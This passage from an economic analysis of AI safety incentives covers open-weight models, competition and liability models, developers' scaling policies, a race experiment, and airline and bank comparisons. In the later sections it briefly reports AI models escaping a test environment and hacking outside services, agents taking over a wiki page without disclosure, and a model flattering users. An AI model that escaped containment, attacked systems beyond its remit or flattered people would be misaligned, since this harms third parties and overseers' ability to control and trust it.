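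Hosts could take over some of the work by monitoring requests, but price competition leaves little money for it. The host in the earlier example has 9 cents left per million tokens after paying machine rent. If monitoring costs 12 cents, the host has to raise its price or lose money. Many customers would probably accept a small increase, since Demirer and colleagues found that most don't just choose the cheapest host. But customers who want to do harm can pick a host that doesn't monitor, or rent a machine and run the model themselves.

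Companies that build products on open-weight models have a commercial incentive to prevent failures that harm their customers. Airbnb, whose assistant uses Qwen, would lose business if the assistant gave guests bad advice, but it has no such incentive to stop a stranger from using another copy of the model to attack a hospital. The main gap in these incentives is therefore harm to outsiders, which nobody in the chain from developer to user has both the means and a strong incentive to prevent.

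### What open weights add to safety

Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model without its developer's permission, as in the research on insecure code from some Chinese models. They can find such flaws in closed models too, but the developer can limit their access or change the model before anyone repeats the test. With the weights, another team can test the same model and look inside it for the cause. Researchers can trace a flaw to its source if the model also comes with its data and training code, as does one that Mozilla describes from a public consortium in Switzerland.

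Finding a flaw in an open-weight model can warn its users and improve the next model, but it does not repair the copies already in use. The benefit of inspection also depends on whether anyone funds it. Moonshot saves money when outsiders test Kimi for free, and could then do less testing itself.

Safety research can spread without published weights. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects other companies to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Gan models publishing safety findings separately from publishing capability findings, and only publishing capability findings removes the contest in the model. Open weights matter more for research that has to change a model or look inside it. Some of this research could make open releases safer. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, Amodei mentions promising work with the company AE Studio on modular training.

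That statement was a reply to an open letter in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others defended open weights. Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI did not sign the letter at first but later did.

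All these companies have a commercial interest in the argument. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers stand to gain from more scrutiny of open ones. It also cites critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, who fear that safety rules could entrench the largest companies.

Open-weight models can provide a different kind of safety by making users less dependent on a single supplier. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*). A hospital that relied on one of those models for urgent work would have needed a replacement at once, and a downloaded model could have served as a backup.

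But the government could act only because the models were closed. It lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after the company added safeguards, according to a video caption in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026). No government could have put the same pressure on a developer whose weights were already on thousands of machines. Having the weights protects customers from losing a model, but it also makes the model hard to withdraw when a regulator has good reason to do so.

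### When the benefits outweigh the risks

The effect of releasing a model's weights depends most on what the model can do. If it adds little to an attacker's abilities, the developer's loss of control does little harm, and customers and researchers still gain. Even Amodei, who runs a company that keeps its model weights closed, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

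The risk of openly releasing stronger models depends largely on how quickly defenders can act. A software company with early access to the best closed model has about six or seven months to find and repair flaws in its software before open-weight models reach the same level. That may be enough time for a well-run company but too little for a small hospital with old systems. Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly help someone weaponise a virus, while defences would take years to put in place even in the best case. In that case, an open release would be dangerous even a year after the closed model's release.

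Whether open weights slow the race depends on whether they reduce the reward for winning more than they reduce developers' ordinary profits, and on whether developers protect their safety work when margins shrink. Nobody has measured either. An agreement among the leading developers to slow down would gain only months if open-weight followers could keep advancing without new closed models to learn from.

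Releasing a model's weights might slow the race, but the developer is certain to lose control of the model. The possible effect on rivals therefore can't justify releasing a model with dangerous capabilities. The developer would need evidence from tests before publication that defenders can cope with a model that nobody can withdraw.

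## When competition rewards safety

In the race models, a disaster harms every developer, and a careful developer gets little credit for its care. Most failures of AI products are smaller and harm the customer first. For example, a coding agent might delete a company's files, or a support chatbot might promise a refund the company never offered. These customers may then switch to a competitor, so a developer with rivals has a commercial reason to prevent such failures.

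### What customers will pay for

Suppose a developer has 1,000 business customers, each of which loses $2,000 a year to the AI model's mistakes. The developer could halve those losses by spending $500,000 a year. Customers who believed this would each pay up to $1,000 a year more, or $1 million in total, so the developer could profit from the work. If they doubted it and would each pay only $400 more, the developer would collect $400,000, which is $100,000 less than the work costs.

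Competition gives developers another reason to invest in safety, because they can lose customers if they don't. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers and earns $3,000 a year from each. If a rival already sells a safer model at the same price, half of those customers might leave, and the developer would lose $1.5 million a year. But customers will leave for this reason only if they can tell which model is safer.

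The incentive mostly disappears when the same damage falls on strangers, such as people whose data a hacker steals with the model's help. Customers won't pay much to prevent that, and a rival that leaves out the safeguard can charge less. The developer has a financial reason to add the safeguard only if the victims can sue it or bad publicity drives customers away.

In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, Frazier (2026) argues that competition will produce safer AI if buyers understand the risks and can choose among models that differ in safety, ability and price. Frazier expects insurers and company boards to examine a model's risks before signing a contract. For example, companies may adopt xAI's Grok more slowly than some versions of ChatGPT with similar abilities because Grok seems riskier. Frazier admits that consumers don't yet have enough choice, since OpenAI has about 60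 percent of the consumer AI market.

Frazier's main historical example is Western Union, which dominated the American telegraph business in the nineteenth century and neglected its network. The example supports the argument about customers, because bad telegraph service mostly harmed people who sent telegrams, but it is weak evidence about harm to outsiders. Frazier concedes that more leading developers may make the worst cases more likely, including loss of control over an AI system and theft of a model's weights, but considers stagnation under a few dominant firms certain and therefore the worse risk.

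Buyers often can't judge an AI product well. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, mention DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and fell short of its promises. In their model, two competing firms build products on one provider's AI, and policies that make the firms compete harder on quality always benefit consumers but reduce the firms' profits. The result concerns quality in general rather than safety, but it suggests that sellers may not want their products to be easy to compare. Independent testers or regulators may have to supply the information buyers need.

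There is some evidence that consumers care how an AI company behaves. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days of the company standing up to the Pentagon over military use of its models. But these customers were reacting to headlines and the app was free to download, so their response doesn't show that a business would pay more for a better-tested model.

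### A provider and its client firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy of Sofia University, deals with failures that cost businesses money. One provider sells access to an AI model to several client firms that compete with each other. In Tsoy's example, the clients are travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. The provider suffers no direct loss, because it doesn't fully control how the agencies train and use the chatbot. Events happen in this order:

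1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each client negotiates its own access fee with the provider.
3. Each client decides how much further safety training to do on its own version.
4. The clients choose how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

The provider invests in safety only because clients will pay a higher fee for a safer model. The two sides negotiate how to split what the client gains by using the model instead of going without it. If a client gains $500,000 and the provider's bargaining power gives it 40 percent, the provider earns $200,000 above its running costs.

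A client's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where *n* is the amount of safety data the provider uses and *k* is the amount the client adds. The first term, *a*, is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce. The exponent β sets how quickly training reduces them. If β is 1, doubling the total amount of training halves these costs, so each further improvement takes more data than the last. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data are less useful to a travel agency than data about its own bookings.

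### Why clients compete on safety

A client with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. The sales it takes are a gain for the client but not for the industry, since they only move from one firm to another.

Tsoy's formulas show how large this effect can be. With five clients whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), an improvement that earns one client $350,000 costs the other four a total of $200,000, so the industry gains only $150,000. If the improvement costs $250,000, the client still makes it, but the industry's total profit falls by $100,000. With β at 1, each client aims for about 53 percent more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit.

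This extra spending is not necessarily wasteful, because safer chatbots lower the clients' costs and customers receive part of the saving. When Tsoy counts customers' gains, the five clients in this example do about 3 percent less safety training than would be best. They would do too much only if their services were more alike, above about 0.59 on the same scale.

Even when competition rewards safety, adding competitors can reduce safety training. If the number of clients in the same market rises from two to five, each one aims for about 17 percent less safety training, because it sells less and so gains less from lowering its costs.

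### Why the provider may invest too little

The provider can often improve safety more cheaply than its clients can, because one improvement to its model helps all of them. For example, five agencies might each plan to spend $200,000 on training the same model not to give legal advice. The provider could do the equivalent work for $600,000, which would save $400,000 overall. But if it could charge each client only 40 percent of the $200,000 that client saves, it would earn $400,000 in extra fees, less than the work would cost, so it would leave the work to the clients.

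The clients could solve this problem by paying the provider an extra $250,000 between them. The provider would then make a profit on the work, and the clients would still be $350,000 better off than if they did it themselves. They don't do this, because each client negotiates alone, after the provider has made its decision.

Tsoy also finds that providers invest more in safety when they charge by subscription than when they charge by the token. A fee per token raises a client's cost for each sale, so the client sells less. In this example, every dollar of profit that a client gives up through a token fee brings the provider only 86 cents, so the provider would earn about $343,000 from the safety work instead of the $400,000 it would earn with subscriptions. Developers sell most access for business software by the token, as earlier sections described.

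A provider with more clients has a stronger incentive to do the work. With ten agencies instead of five, it would earn $800,000 from subscriptions and would go ahead. A large developer therefore has a good reason to fix a common error that annoys thousands of business customers, even if the developer earns only a small part of what the fix is worth to each one.

### What an open-weight alternative changes

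In Tsoy's extension to open-weight models, described in the previous section, clients can bargain for lower fees but the provider invests as much in safety as before. The formulas also imply that clients pay nothing extra for capability when the open-weight model is as capable as the provider's but has had only basic safety training. They can get that capability for the cost of running the open model. If they do some of their own safety training, the provider can charge extra only for the training it saves them. Open weights would then make safety the provider's main selling point. But the extra fees would also have to cover the cost of developing the AI model, which the analysis leaves out.

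Clients that switch to the open-weight model may end up with less safe products. Suppose a client wants 100 units of safety training in total. If its old provider supplied 60, the client added 40, and after switching it does nearly all 100 itself. Its product is as safe as before, but making it safe costs the client more. If the old provider supplied 150, the client added nothing, and after switching it stops at 100, so its product is less safe than before. This assumes that open-weight developers do only basic safety work, which is too pessimistic about some of them.

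Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and studies smaller, more frequent errors that shrink predictably as training data grow. In the analysis, clients consider harm to the public only if it costs them money. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful. That may hold for a chatbot trained not to give legal advice, but Anthropic believes the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 lowered its test scores.

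### Releasing a product too early

Developers also learn about safety from what happens after a release. Choi and colleagues model two firms that can each release an AI product in either of two periods. Each product has the same chance of being unsafe. If a firm releases its product in the first period, everyone knows by the end of that period whether it is safe. If it is unsafe, it causes damage, and the firm pays for part of the damage and withdraws the product. Otherwise, the product stays on sale.

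A firm that waits can test its product privately in the first period. The test never flags a safe product as flawed, but it may miss a flaw. If one firm releases a safe product early and the other follows, the first firm keeps more than half of the market, for instance because its customers don't want to switch or it has learned from their data.

The table applies the model's formulas to two examples. In each period, the firms together make $100 million in profit if the products are safe and lose $100 million if they are unsafe. The two products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is.

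| | Strong head start, perfect test | Weak head start, imperfect test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the products are unsafe | 55% | 60% |
| Market share kept by a firm that releases first | 80% | 60% |
| Unsafe products that the test catches | 100% | 80% |
| Profit per firm if both wait | $22.5m | $9.2m |
| Profit per firm if both release early | $17.5m | $10.0m |
| Profit of a firm that releases early alone | $26.0m | $4.0m |
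| Profit of a firm that waits while its rival releases | $9.0m | $16.0m |

In the first example, releasing in the first period loses $10 million on average (45 percent of $100 million minus 55 percent of $100 million). If both firms wait, each expects half of a market worth $45 million on average, or $22.5 million. A firm that releases alone expects 80 percent of that market, or $36 million, which leaves $26 million after the early loss. Releasing early is therefore better whether the other firm waits ($26 million against $22.5 million) or also releases early ($17.5 million against $9 million). Both firms release early, and each expects $5 million less than if both had waited.

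The outcome depends on the size of the head start. If the first firm kept only 60 percent of the market, releasing alone would bring in $17 million, and both firms would do better to wait.

Similar technologies also encourage early release. A head start is worth having only if the rival's product is also safe, since an unsafe rival leaves the market anyway. The chance that both products are safe is 45 percent when they are alike, but would be only 20 percent if their risks were unrelated. In that case, a firm whose rival waited would earn $34.9 million by waiting and about $31 million by releasing, so neither would gain by releasing first. However, a firm that expected its rival to release early would still earn slightly more by releasing too ($29.9 million against $28.8 million). Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the "fear of missing out".

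### Waiting for someone else to go first

The second example has the opposite problem. If the products are alike, each firm can learn from the other's release whether its own product is safe. The firm that waits gets 40 percent of the market if the product is safe and loses nothing if it isn't, so it earns $16 million on average, while the firm that goes first earns only $4 million. Each therefore waits for the other and ends up with $9.2 million, although each would have earned $10 million if they had released together. Their own tests are less informative than a release, because the tests miss a fifth of unsafe products.

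Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", but it is insufficient only for maximizing the firms' combined profit. Waiting may be better for society. In this example, it is better if customers would gain as much from a safe product as the firms do and an unsafe release would cause more than about $208 million of damage.

Choi and colleagues suggest that governments should support open-weight AI because cheap alternatives would weaken the advantage of going first. But open weights could also make products more alike, since many companies build on the same few published models. Overall, open weights could either increase or reduce the rush to release.

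The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. A developer can't withdraw weights it has published, so the case for releasing early in order to learn is much weaker for open-weight models.

### How much of the damage a developer should pay for

Even a developer with no competitors can release a product too early or too late, because it receives only part of the benefit and pays for only part of the damage. Choi and colleagues find that its interests match society's when

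L = D / (1 + C)

where *L* is what the developer pays if the product is unsafe, *D* is the total damage and *C* is the benefit to customers. All three are multiples of the developer's profit from a safe product.

For example, a safe product might earn the developer $100 million and give customers another $100 million of benefit, while an unsafe one would cause $600 million of damage. The developer receives half the total benefit, so it should pay for half the damage, or $300 million. If it has only one opportunity to release the product, that liability will lead it to do so whenever the risk of the product being unsafe is below 25 percent, which is also the best rule for society. If it had to pay only $100 million, it would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. If it had to pay all $600 million, it would refuse any risk above about 14 percent, and customers would miss out on some products worth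 having.

With two firms, this level of liability makes their combined profit highest when they do what is best for society. But each firm still wants to get ahead of the other, so both may release too early. Firms also can't be held to this level of liability for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that a careful company can use competition to make the whole industry safer. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values. It calls building secure and trustworthy systems a collective responsibility and adds that "the market agrees".

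Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic would have to add stronger protections against misuse and theft. In a February review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it hoped that rivals would introduce similar policies and that these would become industry standards or influence laws. It considers this part of the plan a success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

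The timing fits Anthropic's account but doesn't prove it. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, points out that pressure from regulators could have led all three companies to adopt similar frameworks. Companies can also copy each other in weakening safety commitments. The research group GovAI, in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomes the revised policy's new public risk reports and hopes that other developers will adopt them, but worries that some will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

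A more basic objection is that competition rewards the kinds of safety that customers notice and want. If a coding agent ignores instructions, its users complain, and the developer has to fix the problem or lose them. Customers get no such warning of flaws that cause rare disasters. Consider a flaw that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage to people who don't use the product. The expected damage is $10 million a year, so a safeguard that removes the flaw for $5 million a year is worth having. But the chance that nothing goes wrong in ten years is 99 percent. Over that time, a developer that leaves out the safeguard will save $50 million and probably have the same safety record as one that pays for it.

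Even if most developers copied the careful one, the rest could still cause a disaster. In Polborn's model, the danger depends entirely on the least careful firm, so a race to the top that left out that firm would not reduce the danger. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives". He blames them for stalling binding regulation for years when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

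The same work can prevent both ordinary failures and disasters. Training an agent to stay within the limits its user sets makes it a better product and less likely to do something catastrophic. Customers can therefore pay for some protection against rare harms without intending to. How much protection they get this way depends on the harm. Most customers gain nothing from a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses, and a biologist with a legitimate question may find it a nuisance.

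A better reply is that the race to the top can work through regulation instead of customer demand. A company that adopts a safeguard shows that it is practical and what it costs, which makes it easier for lawmakers to require it of everyone. In the online discussion *responsible scaling policy v3*, one defender of such policies writes that the case for them always depended heavily on their "translating into regulation". On this view, customers only need to keep a careful company in business until the law holds its competitors to the same standard.

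Anthropic says the principles behind voluntary safety policies helped to shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It also admits that the US federal government has moved slowly and that a single company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. It gives the example of protecting a model's weights from theft by the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

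## What firms have done under competitive pressure

The race models predict that developers with close rivals will cut corners, but customers who want dependable products give those developers a reason to take more care. Data on safety spending would help show which pressure is stronger, but few developers disclose any, and the published figures cover only small parts of the total. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic expected roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security. An older version had called for using 1 percent of computing on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. Anthropic replaced that figure with a general requirement in October 2024, according to the change log in the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

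Spending more on safety does not necessarily make a model safer. A developer that spends $20 million on tests and ignores the results may sell a more dangerous model than one that spends $5 million and fixes the problems it finds.

Outsiders can observe how long testers had to examine a model, which results a developer published, what it promised in writing, when it delayed a model and what went wrong. All of this evidence can mislead. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most of these commitments are voluntary. Incident counts make an honest developer look worse than a secretive one. In September 2026, evidence emerged that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, which OpenAI had failed to disclose (Fortune, 2026).

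### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. The Decoder also mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI published the same month, describes a growing set of automated tests that can keep up with more frequent releases, alongside slower "deep dives" by experts.

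The reply is plausible for abilities that a fixed set of questions can measure, since a computer can run thousands of questions overnight. It is less convincing for flaws that nobody has thought to look for, because people need time to find them.

The faster pace may also have causes other than rivalry. OpenAI says that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and a small update may need less testing than a new model. Testing eight small releases for three weeks each takes as much time in total as testing one large release for 24 weeks. But with the small releases, any new flaw that testing misses reaches customers after at most three weeks of testing.

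Less frequent testing can be an improvement. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequency over thoroughness.

The clearest recent case of extra testing time came at the US government's request. According to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners in June 2026 so that the government had time to assess the model's capabilities. The public launch followed on July 9, about two weeks later.

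### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written their competitors' behaviour into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for models that could help cause severe harm through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened, and it can then make the change only if three conditions hold:

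- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025), but its conditions are stricter than many summaries suggest. If every developer followed the same rule and all started with equal safeguards, nobody could be the first to lower them. But a single careless developer could still lead the others to weaken theirs. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 90 out of 100 and a rival's rated 40, the requirement to stay ahead of the rival would allow OpenAI to drop to 41. The only real protection against such a drop is the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

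Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without a formal change in the rules. Whenever OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's safeguards, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. Open-weight releases could matter a great deal in these reviews because their developers can't take them back.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy was stricter in its main text. If a new model matched the capabilities of one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. But a footnote allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, or was about to. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation, but unlike OpenAI, it did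 not promise to remain more careful than the rival.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. In an appendix, it sets out what it will do in three situations, which mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

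| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors at this level have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, with a delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
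| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No specific commitment |

The last row, which is not in Anthropic's appendix, is the situation most of the race models describe. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but does not commit to one. The second commitment resembles the behaviour in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm stops if it can see that the other has stopped. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

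Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". These statements are the best direct evidence that competition has weakened a written safety commitment.

Anthropic's explanation for changing its policy needs some qualification. A company would rather blame its rivals than admit that its own rules were too expensive or too hard to meet. Anthropic also changed the policy in anticipation of a situation that it says has not yet arisen, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones carry on. The new policy describes the old one as binding whatever other developers did, but a footnote in the old policy already allowed an exception.

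Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Looser commitments don't prove that developers have become less careful in practice. To measure the effect on safety, researchers would need to know which tests or safeguards a company then left out.

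### Delays and improvements

Developers have also accepted delays for safety reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). This was OpenAI's first safety pause, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

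OpenAI also extended its monitoring beyond the work it considered riskiest. It estimates that monitoring now adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, or $20 million for every $100 million. By comparison, experts interviewed by Fortune put the computing cost of investigating the July hack at between $4 million and $15 million.

The pause followed a serious accident, so it doesn't show that a developer would accept the same delay to prevent one. It was also partial. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but smaller training runs continued while it gathered evidence about Astra. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale on September 3, 27 days after deciding that the model might have reached that level. The company kept selling its existing models throughout and cut the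 price of GPT-5.6 Sol on August 21. A pause in training mostly costs a developer future sales, which may make it easier to accept than withdrawing a product. (Anthropic announced a delay of its own, to its next model's training, in November.)

Rivals have also improved each other's safety procedures. OpenAI says in its framework that its reports on models' capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track. These changes improve how companies assess and document risk, but they don't show that the safeguards work better.

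Customers can get a flaw fixed faster when it is easy to see, but the wish to please them can also help cause such flaws. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users complained that it flattered them and agreed with bad ideas. OpenAI later wrote that a new training signal based on users' approval had probably contributed to the problem. It also wrote that small trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

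### How open-weight developers compare

Recent ratings generally favour closed developers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published an index in which seven experts graded nine companies. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic led in five of the six areas, though the experts criticised its military work. Developers of both open and closed models failed on existential safety, or protection against threats to humanity's survival. Ranking first in this group is therefore a modest achievement. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (Digital Journal, 2026) also reports both Anthropic's first place and the industry's overall failure.

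Other ratings test the models themselves. In December a new independent tracker found large differences in how safely leading models behave when they work as agents, and open-weight models did worst (Whitehead, 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). The same week, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a model can't get a high score by refusing everything. The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common tricks to get around refusals.

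The leading open-weight developers are all Chinese, and several are much smaller than OpenAI or Google, so it is hard to tell from these ratings whether publishing weights itself makes a developer careless. A small developer has less money for testing, and a Chinese one may face different legal duties and worry about different harms.

Differences in disclosure could explain part of the gap in company grades. Outside experts can't credit a developer for careful testing it doesn't publish. Disclosure matters less for tests of the models themselves, which anyone with access can run.

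Openness affects the results when a test covers a whole service, because a closed developer can add filters around its model. Suppose a closed and an open-weight model each refuse 80 of 100 harmful requests. If the closed developer's filter blocks half of the remaining 20, its service scores 90. The test then makes the closed model look better trained than it is, but it also understates the danger of the open-weight model, because an attacker can remove that model's refusals. Anthropic similarly warned in its May 2025 policy that a model with published weights might never be able to pass the company's tests against misuse.

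Comparisons within one company would be more informative. Researchers could test OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma against closed models of similar ability from the same developers. They could also compare Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.7 Max with its open-weight Qwen 3.8 Max. If Alibaba's refusal training or testing weakened when it released the weights, openness would be a more likely cause than country or size. Comparing American and Chinese open-weight models of similar ability would help show how much country matters.

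### An experiment with a race

Real developers differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate the effect of falling behind, but experimenters can put people in identical races. The July 2026 study mentioned earlier, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, did this with 471 people recruited online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

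Players also earned points each round. They got 1 point each if both chose the safe option and 2 each if both chose the unsafe one. If their choices differed, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player got 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

A winner or a tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The table gives a player's average earnings, in points, under these rules for a nine-round race, the expected length.

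| How the race goes | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always play unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One player makes a single unsafe move, the other none (earnings of the first) | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At the higher risk levels, both players would do much better if they always played safe. But either player can win by half a step with just one unsafe move, leaving the other with about 9 points.

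After the first round, players chose the unsafe move 56 percent of the time at maximum risks of both 60 and 90 percent, although the experimenters had predicted safer play at 90 percent. Players chose it 64 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 10 percent, a condition the experimenters added later. People's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices, as the experimenters had expected it would.

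The result about falling behind came from a later search for other patterns, based on 2,888 choices by 338 people. In the fullest analysis, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about 34 percent if both players had just played safe. A player who would otherwise have chosen the unsafe move half the time would choose it about 57 percent of the time when one step behind. The result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when first-round choices were excluded (p = 0.11).

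The pattern also seems to reverse after a player's own unsafe move. The same estimates imply that players who were ahead were then more likely to play unsafe again, with odds about 19 percent higher for each step of their lead if the rival had played safe. Since more than half of all moves were unsafe, the study's title is stronger than its data support.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. If it was unsafe, the odds that the player would choose the unsafe move rose by about 84 percent. In the same example, that would raise the probability from 50 to 65 percent. This is consistent with developers matching each other's shortcuts, although it doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

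Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. It also left out harm to rivals and the public. People playing for a few pounds don't have a company's lawyers, regulators or reputation to think about. The result gives a reason to look for similar behaviour among developers, but it can't be used to estimate how common that behaviour is.

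### Airlines and the cost of low profits

Older industries have longer records of competition and harm. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the financial results of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their later accidents and less serious incidents. Less profitable airlines tended to have more of both, and the link was strongest among smaller carriers. This supports the worry that a price war could lead AI developers, especially small ones, to cut safety spending.

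Rose studied airlines' profits, which can fall for reasons other than competition, such as a recession or expensive fuel, so the study doesn't show that more competitors mean more accidents. American airlines' accident rates continued to fall after Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, even though fares came under pressure.

AI developers also differ from airlines, which find it harder to save money by cutting safety. Regulators inspect aircraft and can ground them, accidents are public, and passengers avoid airlines they consider dangerous. AI developers face no comparable inspections in most places, and the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model used to carry it out. Low profits may also put less pressure on AI developers to cut spending, since investors have covered OpenAI's losses for years. A better test would be whether developers cut safety work when outside funding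 becomes scarce.

### Banks and the value of staying in business

In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) asked why American banks had become more fragile. For decades, limits on new banks and branches had protected existing banks from competition and made their licences valuable. A bank that failed would lose that value, so it had a reason to be careful. As states loosened the limits, licences became less valuable, while deposit insurance gave most depositors little reason to punish a risky bank.

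Keeley compared large banking companies from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, using the market value of their assets as a sign of market power. Those with more market power held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests these depositors considered them safer. Gan's model follows the same logic, with developers racing harder if competition reduces what they would be worth without the prize.

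Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* by including borrowers' choices. Suppose a company borrows $100 and can choose between a project that is certain to return $112 and one with an even chance of returning $117 or nothing. If the risky project fails, the company can't repay the loan but loses no money of its own. At 4 percent interest, it earns $8 from the safe project and an average of $6.50 from the risky one. At 10 percent, it earns $2 from the safe project and an average of $3.50 from the risky one. A bank with little competition can charge the higher rate and may end up with riskier borrowers.

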